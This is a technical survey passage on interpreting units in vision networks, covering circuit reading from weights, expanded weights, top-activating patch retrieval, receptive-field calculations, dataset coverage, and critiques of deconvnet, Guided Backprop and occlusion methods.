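In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) first worked out what the units in two neighbouring layers respond to, using synthetic images from activation maximization, the dataset images that activate each unit most, and other tests. They then read the weights between those units, without trying to turn higher-layer weights into pixels. They call a group of labelled features and the weights connecting them a *circuit*.

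For example, a unit in the fourth layer of InceptionV1 detects small circles. Its strongest inputs come from several units in the layer below that detect tiny curves, and from one that detects very small circles. The curve detectors build their curves from short edges. Labeling each slice of the fourth-layer unit's weights with what its input unit detects makes the slices much easier to interpret. The slice for a detector of the top arc of a circle, for instance, should have positive weights in the upper part of the window. Without the labels, the same slices could equally belong to a detector for stars or squares.

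Olah and colleagues describe in more detail the weights of larger curve detectors, which are one layer further up and respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. The 5×5 slice that connects an early curve detector to a larger one of the same orientation has strong positive weights arranged along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. A short piece of curve therefore raises the total at any point along the larger curve, if its direction is roughly right. Early detectors for the opposite orientation lower the total at the same points. For larger detectors with other orientations, the whole pattern of weights rotates.

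They then set all the weights by hand according to this description and got units that behaved much like the originals. This is good evidence for their reading, because a description that left out something important would have produced a poor copy. The account is still incomplete, because the trained curve detectors also have many small weights that Olah and colleagues do not understand.

Similar circuits exist outside convolutional networks. In three vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identifies curve detectors that combine lines at different angles.

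### Carrying weights across layers

Many of InceptionV1's 5×5 filters do not take input directly from the previous layer's units. A *bottleneck*, a convolution with 1×1 windows, first combines the channels into a much smaller number. Bottleneck units often respond to several unrelated things and are hard to label. Voss and colleagues skip over them by multiplying the weights on either side, which gives what they call *expanded weights*. At stride 1, the expanded weight of a unit on an earlier channel $c$ at offset $d$ is

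$$E_c(d)=\sum_m\sum_e V_m(e)\,U_{m,c}(d-e)$$

where $V_m(e)$ is the unit's weight on intermediate channel $m$ at offset $e$, and $U_{m,c}$ holds the weights of channel $m$ on channel $c$. The formula adds up every route from the earlier channel to the unit and ignores the rectifiers along the way.

Expanded weights can be simpler than the layer-by-layer view. Unit 208 in the fifth layer gets its strongest input from five units that each contrast black-and-white with colour. Its expanded weights on the layer before those five show that, together, they make unit 208 respond when there is no colour in the centre.

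Ignoring the rectifiers can also hide a strong connection. Unit 345 in the same layer detects object boundaries. Some of its inputs respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, and it combines detectors for both arrangements. A fine-texture unit two layers back excites one kind of detector and inhibits the other, so its expanded weights on unit 345 nearly cancel, even though it strongly affects unit 345 through both routes. This is the opposite-edges example in a real network. Carrying expanded weights back to the pixels would give the sums of filters that Lee and colleagues drew, with the same weakness.

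In such cases, Voss and colleagues suggest that, instead of reading the weights alone, researchers calculate the effect of one unit on another for particular images, or find the largest effect that any input could produce.

### Where the labels come from

Understanding a circuit depends on labelling its units correctly, and some units have no single good label. InceptionV1 has a car detector with positive weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no separate car detector, and the existing one feeds several units that mainly respond to dogs. Someone who had labelled those units "dog" could not explain their weights from the car detector. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one slice of weights stands for 25 possible connections. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse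 autoencoders* (2025) gives the number of such units as the reason early circuit analysis was less effective in later layers.

In 2026 researchers began to use large language models to test whether a capable enough reader could get the labels from the weights alone. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, all the weights of small convolutional image classifiers as text. The model could not run code and was not given the class names. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it found a real pattern in the last layer's weights that separates vehicles from animals. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, the model still found the group of vehicles under its new numbers, but it named the classes by CIFAR-10's usual order and was wrong about all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted.

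Another of Ahmed's networks classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy. The model reading its weights correctly linked a greenish feature to one of the outputs, but called that output "frog" when it was for trees. In both cases, the model got the grouping from the weights and the names from its memory of a famous dataset. Most of these experiments were single runs, and the model reported reading only a small part of the middle layers, so a more thorough reader might do better.

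*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports both a success and a similar limit in reading the weights of small networks that play simple video games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written one network's weights directly, without training, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models, which could analyse the weights with code but not run the network, each translated it into a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. So rectifiers do not make weights unreadable in principle.

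Trained networks, which use nearly all their weights, were much harder to read. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and gave Astra the weights, with labels such as "agent" and "obstacles" for the input channels. Astra worked out where things were on the board, which is visible in the first layer, but mostly missed how the games worked, including which action hits a target.

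Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use images to decide which weights matter. They trained a second network to imitate the internal calculations of a vision transformer, with only a few of its features active at a time, and read the weights between those features. A large weight has no effect if its two features are never active together, so they multiplied each weight by the share of cases in which both are active. To test the result, they picked the ten most important features for a class, replaced their activations with the average, and measured the accuracy over 50 ImageNet classes.

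| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by joint activity | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by weight × joint activity | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Features selected by weights alone matter more than random ones. In all three models, combining the weights with joint activity works better than using either alone, and the gain is largest for CLIP. Measuring joint activity requires running the network on images. Chen and colleagues also use images to name the features, by looking at the images that activate each one most.

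## Finding the patches that activate a filter most

Patch retrieval finds the inputs that give a unit its highest activations, without examining the unit's weights. It requires only the trained network and a large set of images, and it works the same way in every layer. The result is a row of image patches, from which a person guesses what the unit responds to.

### The search

For one unit, the search has six steps:

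1. Run every image in the dataset through the network.
2. In the unit's feature map for each image, find the largest activation and record its value and position.
3. Sort the records by value, highest first.
4. Go down the list and drop any patch that largely overlaps one already kept.
5. For each remaining record, work out the receptive field at that position and cut that region out of the image.
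6. Display the first $k$ patches, often 9 or 16.

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) describes nearly the same procedure for networks that play Atari video games. It has no equivalent of step 4, which is unnecessary when the search keeps only one record per image. But some searches keep several positions per image or treat overlapping regions of a photograph as separate images. Neighbouring conv5 receptive fields in AlexNet, for example, share 90% of their area, so slightly shifted copies of a single dog could fill the whole display. The usual remedy is *non-maximum suppression*, which keeps the highest-scoring patch and discards any others that overlap it by more than a set amount.

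One pass over the dataset gives the activations of all units, so the need to test each unit on a large image set is less of a drawback than Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) suggest in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The program only has to keep the best few records for each unit. For AlexNet's 1,376 convolutional filters, keeping 16 patches each makes 22,016 patches.

Girshick and colleagues call the method *non-parametric* because it does not fit a model of the unit. A parametric method might find the Gabor function that best predicts the unit's activations. This would give a compact description of every unit, even one that responds to text, which a Gabor function describes poorly. Zeiler and Fergus similarly object to an earlier method that approximates a unit by a quadratic function around its preferred stimulus. They argue that the range of inputs a higher-layer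 unit accepts is too complex for a quadratic approximation. The disadvantage of having no model is that the retrieved patches alone do not predict how the unit will respond to new images. A person first has to turn them into a description that can be tested.

### Cutting out a conv5 patch

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. The following calculation is for conv5 in the version of AlexNet with a 227-pixel input, along one axis. Pixels and positions are both numbered from 0.

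Position $i$ in conv1 covers pixels $4i$ to $4i+10$, so its centre is pixel $5+4i$. Position $i$ in pool1 takes in conv1 positions $2i$ to $2i+2$, and the middle one has its centre at $5+4(2i+1)=9+8i$. The same step from conv2 to pool2 gives $9+8(2i+1)=17+16i$. The convolutions after conv1 don't move the centres, because each has just enough padding to keep its map the same size as its input. A conv5 receptive field therefore has its centre at pixel $17+16i$ and extends 81 pixels to either side:

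$$\text{first pixel}=17+16i-81,\qquad \text{last pixel}=17+16i+81$$

At $i=6$, the middle of the 13 positions, the patch is centred on pixel 113 and runs from pixel 32 to pixel 194. At $i=0$ the field runs from −64 to 98, so 64 of its 163 columns lie outside the image. Only positions 4 to 8 have fields wholly inside the image, which over both axes gives 25 of the map's 169 positions.

For the other positions, a program can crop the patch to the part inside the image or fill the rest with the average colour. The fill only approximates what the network received, because the network pads its feature maps with zeros. An area of average colour would pass through conv1 first, where any filter with a positive bias would give a positive activation.

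### What early searches found

Girshick and colleagues searched for the patches that most activate pool5 units. They had built an object detector that cuts about 2,000 overlapping regions out of each photograph, stretches each one to 227×227 pixels and runs it through a copy of AlexNet. To visualize a pool5 unit at a fixed position, they treated it as a detector and ranked about 10 million regions by its activation. The regions came from the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, an object-detection benchmark with 20 categories. They then removed overlapping regions and displayed the top 16. They had trained the network on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on other VOC photographs, so almost none of the regions had appeared in its training data.

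Six of the 256 pool5 units were displayed as a representative sample. One responded to people, one to text, one to red blobs and one to reflections on shiny surfaces. Another responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

To keep different kinds of match visible, Girshick and colleagues avoided averaging each unit's 16 patches into a single picture. For the unit that responds to dog faces and dots, the average would probably be a blur that resembles neither.

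The activation for each region is also printed, apparently as a fraction of the highest in its row. The sixteenth region has an activation of 0.9 for the unit that responds to people and 0.6 for the red-blob unit. So the same number of patches can cover a narrow or a fairly wide range of activations.

Girshick and colleagues suggest that the network combines a small number of category-specific features with a distributed representation of shape, texture, colour and material. Their pictures are weak evidence for how much of the network is devoted to each. The main text shows six units, which are not a random sample, and an appendix shows 20 more with 24 regions each, so readers can see at most 26 of the 256. The 10 million regions also come from only 4,952 photographs, so they are much less varied than 10 million regions from separate photographs would be.

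Zeiler and Fergus took a random subset of the feature maps in layers 2 to 5 of their AlexNet-like network. For each map, they showed the patches from the ImageNet validation images that produced its nine highest activations. Next to each patch, they showed a projection of the activation back to pixels.

| Layer | What the units responded to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Corners and other combinations of edges and colours | – |
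| 3 | Similar textures | Mesh patterns, text |
| 4 | Patterns more specific to one category | Dog faces, birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses | Keyboards, dogs |

The patches for a unit varied more than its projections did. For one layer-5 unit, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, and only the projections indicated that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

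Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the strongest activation of some units during training. The picture sometimes changed abruptly because a different image now produced the strongest activation. A single top patch is therefore a poor basis for describing a unit.

### Whole images, patches and masks

In AlexNet, the receptive field limits which pixels can affect a filter's activation, so it is clear which patch to crop. Vision transformers have no such limit, because after the first step each position can use information from the whole image. Many studies of them therefore show whole images.

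*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that whole images often didn't show what features in early layers respond to, because such a feature may be active in only one of the transformer's square patches. When the display also included the most active patches, even early features became interpretable. One first-layer feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner lay within one patch. The study covers about 6,600 features from three transformers, and human annotators found a progression from colours and lines to objects, similar to the one in the table above. These features come from a *sparse autoencoder* rather than from single filters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at a time.

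A square from a transformer is also less informative than a patch from AlexNet. It marks where the feature was active, but in later layers, what activated it may be elsewhere in the image.

*NeuronEye* (2026) displays the top patches with the non-activating regions masked, so the viewer doesn't have to search the whole image. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranks 50,000 generated images, rather than photographs, for each unit. A model that handles both images and text, rather than a person, then judges whether the top 20 show one visual feature or several unrelated ones.

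| Study | Images searched | Display for each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Girshick and colleagues | About 10 million regions of 4,952 photographs | 16 or 24 regions, with the receptive field outlined |
| Zeiler and Fergus | ImageNet validation photographs | 9 patches with projections |
| Such and colleagues | Frames from the network's own games | Frames with the patch outlined |
| *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* | 50,000 generated images | 20 images with maps of the activation |

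Such and colleagues had watched a network's activations while it played the submarine game *Seaquest* and noticed a third-layer unit that seemed to respond to submarines. For that unit, the search then returned patches containing submarines. This independent check confirms that the search and the cropping worked, but both observations come from the same kind of game frames, so both could lead to the same mistake about what the unit responds to.

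### A filter with a known answer

We know the weights of a first-layer filter, so we can calculate what retrieval should return for it and compare. As before, $x$ is the list of a patch's pixel values and $w$ is the filter's weights. Suppose the patches follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each entry of $\Sigma$ measures how much two pixels vary together. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so their entries are large.

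The filter's output, before the bias and the rectifier, is $y=w\cdot x$. We can split every patch into a part that is proportional to $y$ and a remainder $d$:

$$x=a\,y+d,\qquad a=\frac{\Sigma w}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$$

The covariance between $x$ and $y$ is $\Sigma w$, and the variance of $y$ is $w^{\top}\Sigma w$. The covariance between $d$ and $y$ is therefore $\Sigma w-a\,(w^{\top}\Sigma w)=0$. Uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent, so the remainder averages to zero at every value of $y$, which leaves

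$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]=\frac{\Sigma w}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}\,y$$

The average patch at a given response has the pattern $\Sigma w$, which can differ from $w$. The same holds for the average of all patches above a threshold, so the bias and the rectifier make no difference. (The calculation ignores the choice of the best position in each image.)

The table shows three filters on patches of three pixels in a row. Each pixel has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours and 0.81 between the two outer pixels. The last column is $\Sigma w$, rescaled so that its largest value is 1.

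| Filter | Weights | Average top patch |
|---|---|---|
| Middle pixel only | 0, 1, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.9 |
| Bright bar with dark sides | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | −0.05, 1, −0.05 |
| Edge | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

The first filter gives zero weight to the outer pixels, but its top patches are bright all the way across. At a response of 4, each outer pixel averages 3.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.44. Judging by the patches alone, a reader would think the filter responds to bright areas. In the second row, the dark sides almost disappear from the average patch, although the filter gives them half as much weight as the centre. The edge filter's average patch has the same pattern as the filter because that pattern is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, which means that multiplying it by $\Sigma$ only rescales it. For large patches with the same statistics at every position, stripes that fill the window are approximately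 eigenvectors too.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the best patch has the pattern of the weights, because that result applies to all patches of equal contrast, including ones that photographs rarely contain. Among patches that are equally probable in the dataset, the one with the highest response has the pattern $\Sigma w$, so the retrieved patches depend on the image set as well as on the filter.

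That dependence can be useful. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, give an example with two pixels. The first contains a signal plus interference, and the second contains only the same interference. The filter that recovers the signal has weights 1 and −1, because subtracting the second pixel cancels the interference. The patches that produce a high response average to the pattern (1, 0), which is the signal. The weights show how the filter isolates the signal, but the patches are a better guide to what it detects.

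Kindermans and colleagues call $w$ the filter and $a$ the pattern. Brain researchers already used the same formula to interpret weights fitted to recordings. For example, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to find the brain areas that contributed to a speech decoder's output.

Kindermans and colleagues then measured how similar filters and patterns are in the 16-layer VGG network. For each unit, they took a candidate pattern, removed the part of the input that it accounted for, and checked how well the remainder predicted the unit's output. The better the pattern, the worse this prediction should be. Using the weights as the pattern worked to some extent in the first layer, but in higher layers it was hardly better than a random direction. Patterns estimated from ImageNet images did much better in all layers. So even if we had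 labels for all of a higher unit's inputs, we could not read its typical input from the weights.

Multiplying the average patch by $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns $\Sigma w$ back into $w$, but this correction is reliable only for Gaussian images, and photographs are far from Gaussian. Neuroscientists use it to estimate what a neuron responds to from the average image that precedes its electrical pulses. *Maximally informative dimensions* tests it on a simulated neuron with a known filter. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the corrected average scored about 0.14, and an alternative that does not assume Gaussian images scored about 0.9. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* traces the failure to an extra term that appears in the average when images are not Gaussian. So although $\Sigma w$ is a good guide to the kind of distortion to expect, we can't rely on $\Sigma^{-1}$ to undo it for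 photographs.

### From patches to a claim about the unit

"This unit detects dog faces" is a much stronger claim than "these 16 patches, which contain dog faces, activate the unit most". To get from the patches to the claim, we need five premises:

1. **Coverage.** The dataset contains the things that the unit responds to.
2. **Cause.** What the patches have in common causes the response. If they all show birds on branches, to use an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch, and it takes further experiments to find out which part matters.
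3. **Representativeness.** The strongest responses are like the weaker ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the top nine may show only one of several kinds of input, a problem that precision and recall can measure.
4. **Choice of unit.** The single unit is the right thing to describe, rather than some combination of units.
5. **Reading.** Viewers correctly recognize what the patches have in common, which researchers can check with human subjects.

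Either premise can fail while the other holds. The second fails for the single-pixel filter in the previous example, even with unlimited data, because the whole patch tends to be bright when the filter responds, but only the middle pixel causes the response. The rest of this section tests the first premise.

### Patterns that the dataset lacks

A search returns $k$ patches whatever the dataset contains. If the dataset lacks the pattern that a unit responds to most, the search returns patches that activate the unit less strongly, and they may look just as convincing. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit in a copy of AlexNet that responds to both human and lion faces. A search through family photographs would make the unit look like a detector of human faces.

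A rough calculation shows how rare a pattern can be before this becomes likely. The table gives the expected number of photographs with the pattern, assuming the pattern is equally common in all three datasets.

| How common the pattern is | VOC 2007 test (4,952) | ImageNet validation (50,000) | ImageNet training (1.2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 120 |
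| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 12 |

If a pattern appears in one photograph out of 10,000, there is a 61% chance that the VOC test set has no example of it. The ImageNet validation set would have about five. In a display of nine patches from ImageNet, weaker responses to something else would fill the other places, and a viewer could mistake them for a second meaning of the unit. Printing the activation next to each patch helps, because a sharp drop after the fifth would suggest that the rest don't show the same pattern.

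The premise is defensible because training adjusts a unit's weights only in response to the training images, so a pattern that never occurs in them can't have shaped the unit. A search of the training set, or of a large set like it, should therefore cover whatever the unit learned to respond to.

But a unit can also respond strongly to patterns that were not in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues describe running activation maximization from random pixels, with no constraint to keep the image realistic. This can produce a fine-grained pattern that looks like nothing to a person but strongly activates a network's "bell pepper" output. Searching through photographs would not find such a pattern. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) likewise gives limited data coverage as a reason to synthesize images, since units often respond to concepts that natural images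 do not fully represent.

The difference mostly disappears when the synthesis must produce realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues report a version that searches among the outputs of an image generator, and its results look similar to the nine validation images that activate each unit most. This suggests, but only weakly, that no very different photograph would activate the unit more, because the generator learned to imitate ImageNet images and so probably has many of the same gaps.

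The assumption of coverage is therefore fair for ordinary photographs like those in training, but false for the full range of possible images. A search can only find the stimulus that activates a filter most among the images searched.

### The same units with two datasets

Two large photo datasets can suggest different descriptions of the same unit. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that recognized 365 kinds of scene. They labelled its units once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with 10,103 images from Pascal.

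A program called NetDissect chose the labels, so differences between human viewers did not affect them. People had already outlined and named the objects in both datasets. NetDissect compares those outlines with the areas where a unit is highly active and names the unit after the object whose outlines overlap those areas best. It measures overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area, and Ramaswamy and colleagues used a threshold of 0.04.

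| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Score | Label from Pascal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | car | 0.218 | car | 0.156 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 341 | sea | 0.153 | boat | 0.076 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |

In the second-to-last layer, 123 units scored above the threshold with both datasets. Of these, 69 had radically different labels according to the appendix, or 60 according to the main text. Either way, about half the descriptions depended on the dataset.

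Some of the 69 disagreements are less serious than they sound, because they pair things that often occur together or look alike, such as sea and boat, desk and television, or car and bus. The two datasets also have different lists of names, so the program sometimes had to use a different word for a similar thing. Other pairs, such as pool table and horse, are harder to reconcile.

Unit 239 may well respond to both pool tables and horses, and other units with conflicting labels may also respond to two concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by scoring each of the 69 units on the label from the other dataset. Only seven reached 0.04, and they conclude that multiple meanings do not explain the disagreement. But this test has the same coverage problem as the labels. Unit 239 scores 0.069 for pool tables in ADE20k and 0.0 in Pascal, which is also the score it would get if Pascal had no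 labelled pool tables. Even when a concept is present but rare, the unit's responses to everything else increase the combined area and keep the score low.

The datasets differ greatly in content. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A unit that responds weakly to both animals and furniture could easily get an animal label from Pascal and a furniture label from ADE20k.

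Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a dataset similar to the one used in training. To measure the similarity, they suggest retraining only the network's last layer on the new dataset, using the original network's predictions as the correct answers, and checking how often the retrained network agrees with the original. The agreement was 75.7% for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal, so ADE20k is probably the better choice for this network. The agreement was 89.3% for a bird classifier and test images from its own dataset.

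This is good advice for finding out what a unit learned to do. It is less suitable for predicting how the unit will behave on other kinds of images, because searching only images like the training data cannot reveal unexpected responses to different ones. If a network trained on scenes is then used on photographs of farm animals, the search needs to include horses, even if ADE20k has few of them.

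Choosing images that match each network's training can also make two networks harder to compare. Such and colleagues search frames from each network's own games, and networks trained by different methods may play differently. In *Seaquest*, two of the methods reached similar situations, while the method that produced the submarine unit reached different ones. Differences between two networks' patches could therefore reflect the situations each network reached instead of what its units respond to. Running the same frames through both networks would rule out that explanation.

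## Which part of a patch causes the response

The part of a patch that causes a response can be easy to miss. For the layer-5 unit that seemed to respond to grass, Zeiler and Fergus's projections left out the objects in the foreground. Someone with only the patches would probably have studied those objects and found no pattern.

More often, the patches have the opposite problem and share too many features, as with the birds on branches. Suppose a unit responds only to branches, and 90% of the branch photographs in the dataset also contain a bird. The chance that all nine top patches contain a bird is then 39% ($0.9^9$). If birds and branches always occurred together, a unit that adds $p$ for a bird and $q$ for a branch would have an activation of $p+q$ on every photograph containing them, so even unlimited photographs would not be enough to determine $p$ and $q$ separately.

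To separate them, researchers either trace the activation back through the network or change the image and measure the activation again.

### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus traced activations with a *deconvnet*, which runs the layers of the trained network in reverse. It has no weights of its own and needs no training. To project one activation from one image:

1. Run the image through the network. In each max-pooling window, record which position had the largest activation.
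2. Keep the activation of interest and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. If the layer ends in pooling, *unpool*: put each value back at its recorded position and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify, which sets negative values to zero.
5. Apply the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. This adds a copy of each filter's weights, multiplied by the value at that position, to the maps of the layer below.
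6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the result is an image.

The projection looks like a small piece of the original photograph, with some structures stronger than others. Zeiler and Fergus interpret the stronger structures as the ones that contributed most to the activation.

Step 4 is the questionable step. Plain backpropagation calculates the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, which gives the unit's exact template for the image. The deconvnet instead ignores which filters were active and keeps only the positive values as it passes the signal back. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) compares both rules with a third, Guided Backprop, which applies them together.

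The difference matters even for the earlier second-layer unit that gives the edge filter $w$ a weight of 1 and its opposite $-w$ a weight of 0.5. For a light-to-dark edge, only $-w$ is active, and the unit's activation is 3. The deconvnet passes back 3 × 1 = 3 to $w$ and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to $-w$. Both values are positive, so the picture is $3w-1.5w=1.5w$, a dark-to-light edge, which is the reverse of the edge in the image.

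| Method | Values kept at a rectifier on the way back | Picture for a light-to-dark edge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain backpropagation | Those of filters that were active for the image | Light to dark |
| Deconvnet | Positive ones | Dark to light |
| Guided Backprop | Positive ones of filters that were active | Light to dark |

This small network has no pooling. In a network with pooling, the recorded positions add information about the image. This makes the pictures much more realistic but raises a different objection.

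### Does the projection redraw the image?

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the deconvnet and Guided Backprop partly reconstruct the input image, whatever the network has learned. Their proof starts with random filters. Suppose the weights of each filter are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, and take only the filters that are active for a patch $y$. Their average is

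$$\mathbb{E}[w\mid w\cdot y>0]=c\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

Every active filter has a positive component along $y$, while the components in other directions cancel out. Adding up many active filters therefore reconstructs the patch, even though no filter has learned anything about it. Guided Backprop does this sum directly, because it keeps only active filters. The deconvnet mostly selects active filters too, through pooling, because the largest activation in a window is usually positive and pooling records its position.

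The experimental results are consistent with this account. In a random network with one convolutional layer, the deconvnet turned a photograph of a cat into noise. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling, the cat became recognizable. In a 16-layer VGG network with random weights, the deconvnet reproduced the cat in fine detail.

Training does change the projections. Those from the trained VGG network left out parts of the image, because the learned filters don't respond to every kind of patch. But the projections hardly changed when Nie and colleagues projected the output for a different category, or when a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a busby, a kind of fur hat.

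These results are for category outputs, and the explanation for the trained network relies on its fully connected layers. A projection from a convolutional unit never passes through those layers, so that explanation doesn't directly apply to the grass unit.

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) ran a test closer to the grass case. They kept the recorded positions from one image and separately projected the most active unit, a random unit, and a random mixture of all units from AlexNet's pool5 layer. The resulting pictures barely differed, and differed even less when the projection started from the output layer. They conclude that the projection depends mainly on the recorded information and only weakly on the chosen unit. The image itself still gives some information about the unit, since researchers choose it for its high activation, but that information is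 available before any projection.

This makes it less certain that the unit responds to grass. The projections leave out the foreground objects, so they don't seem to simply redraw the patches. However, learned first-layer filters respond mainly to edges, and grass is full of fine edges, so projections of other units from the same patches might also emphasize the grass. Comparing those projections with this unit's would be a simple control.

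*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more general test, which replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and checks whether the picture changes. Plain gradients changed, but Guided Backprop's pictures did not, even when all the weights were random. Guided Backprop's pictures also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. The paper did not test the deconvnet, but Guided Backprop is a modification of it.

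In reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of this test depends on the images. A photograph with one prominent object may give similar pictures for trained and random networks because there is little else to highlight. The test images in this study therefore contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backprop then highlighted the right object, and its pictures for trained and random networks clearly differed. This suggests that Guided Backprop carries some information about what a network learned, at least when applied to outputs. The result does not address Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding about single units.

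Zeiler and Fergus had also checked their projections by moving a grey square across three test images and measuring the total activation in the strongest layer-5 feature map for each. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, which was a dog's face in one image, text on a car in another and human faces in the third. The projections showed the right region for these three units, but the examples did not include grass.

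The car image also shows why it matters whether we measure a unit's activation or the network's classification. The strongest layer-5 unit responded to the text, but the classification depended most on a wheel, so a map of what affects the classification would have misled us about the unit.

### Covering the image piece by piece

Zhou and colleagues applied occlusion systematically to single units. For each unit, they selected the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000. They made many copies of each image, each with a randomized 11×11-pixel patch covering a different place. The patch moved in steps of 3 pixels. A 227-pixel-wide image has 73 such positions along each axis, which gives 5,329 copies, consistent with their figure of about 5,000.

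If $x$ is the original image and $x_p$ is the copy with the patch at position $p$, the change in activation is

$$D(p)=a(x)-a(x_p)$$

A large change means the covered area is important to the unit's response. Plotting $D$ for all positions gives a map for one image. Zhou and colleagues centred each map on the unit's most active position, then averaged the maps over the top images. The average shows the unit's empirical receptive field.

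The method uses only the ordinary forward calculation, so it doesn't depend on how a rectifier should work in reverse. But applying it to ten images for each of the 256 pool5 units would take about 13.6 million runs of the network, compared with 200,000 for the search that found the images.

The table compares the empirical widths with the widths calculated from the architecture, for one network trained on places and one trained on ImageNet. Widths are in pixels. The last column gives the share of the calculated area that the empirical field covers in the places network.

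| Layer | Calculated | Places network | ImageNet network | Share of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 88% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 31% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 28% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 21% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 14% |

At pool5, about 86% of a patch cropped to the full receptive field has little measurable effect on the unit. A viewer's description based on something near the edge of the patch is probably wrong. Zhou and colleagues used the smaller regions to mask the images they gave crowd workers to label.

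The two networks' widths differ by less than 2 pixels in every layer, even though they were trained on different photographs. This suggests that the architecture largely determines the empirical size too. One reason is that central pixels have more routes to the unit. For example, with two layers of 3-pixel windows at stride 1, the receptive field is 5 pixels wide, and its pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the unit.

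The 72-pixel width is approximate. A patch centred 5 pixels outside the receptive field still overlaps it, so the measured width depends on the patch size and on how small a change counts as zero. The ± range around the pool5 average is also wide, from 52 to 92 pixels, or 7% to 22% of the area. A unit that responds to large areas of background could depend on much more of the patch than a typical unit.

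### What occlusion misses

Covering one part of the image at a time works well when each part adds to the activation independently of the others, but units can also combine parts in other ways. In the table, $L$ is 1 when the left eye of a face is visible and 0 when it is covered, and $R$ is defined the same way for the right eye.

| Unit's activation | Both visible | Left covered | Right covered | Both covered |
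|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L+R$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(L,R)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(0,\,L+R-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit with activation $\max(L,R)$ responds fully to either eye alone. Covering one eye at a time doesn't change its activation, so its occlusion map is blank, even though the eyes are all it responds to. Max pooling computes this kind of maximum. The unit in the last row needs both eyes, and its map marks each one as responsible for the entire activation. Covering two places at once would distinguish these cases, but 5,329 positions make about 14 million pairs per image.

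Grass is difficult for the same reason. An 11×11 patch covers only 0.3% of a pool5 receptive field, so plenty of grass remains visible around it. The map would probably show a small change almost everywhere and no clear region. A larger occluder would help with grass but would locate small features less precisely.

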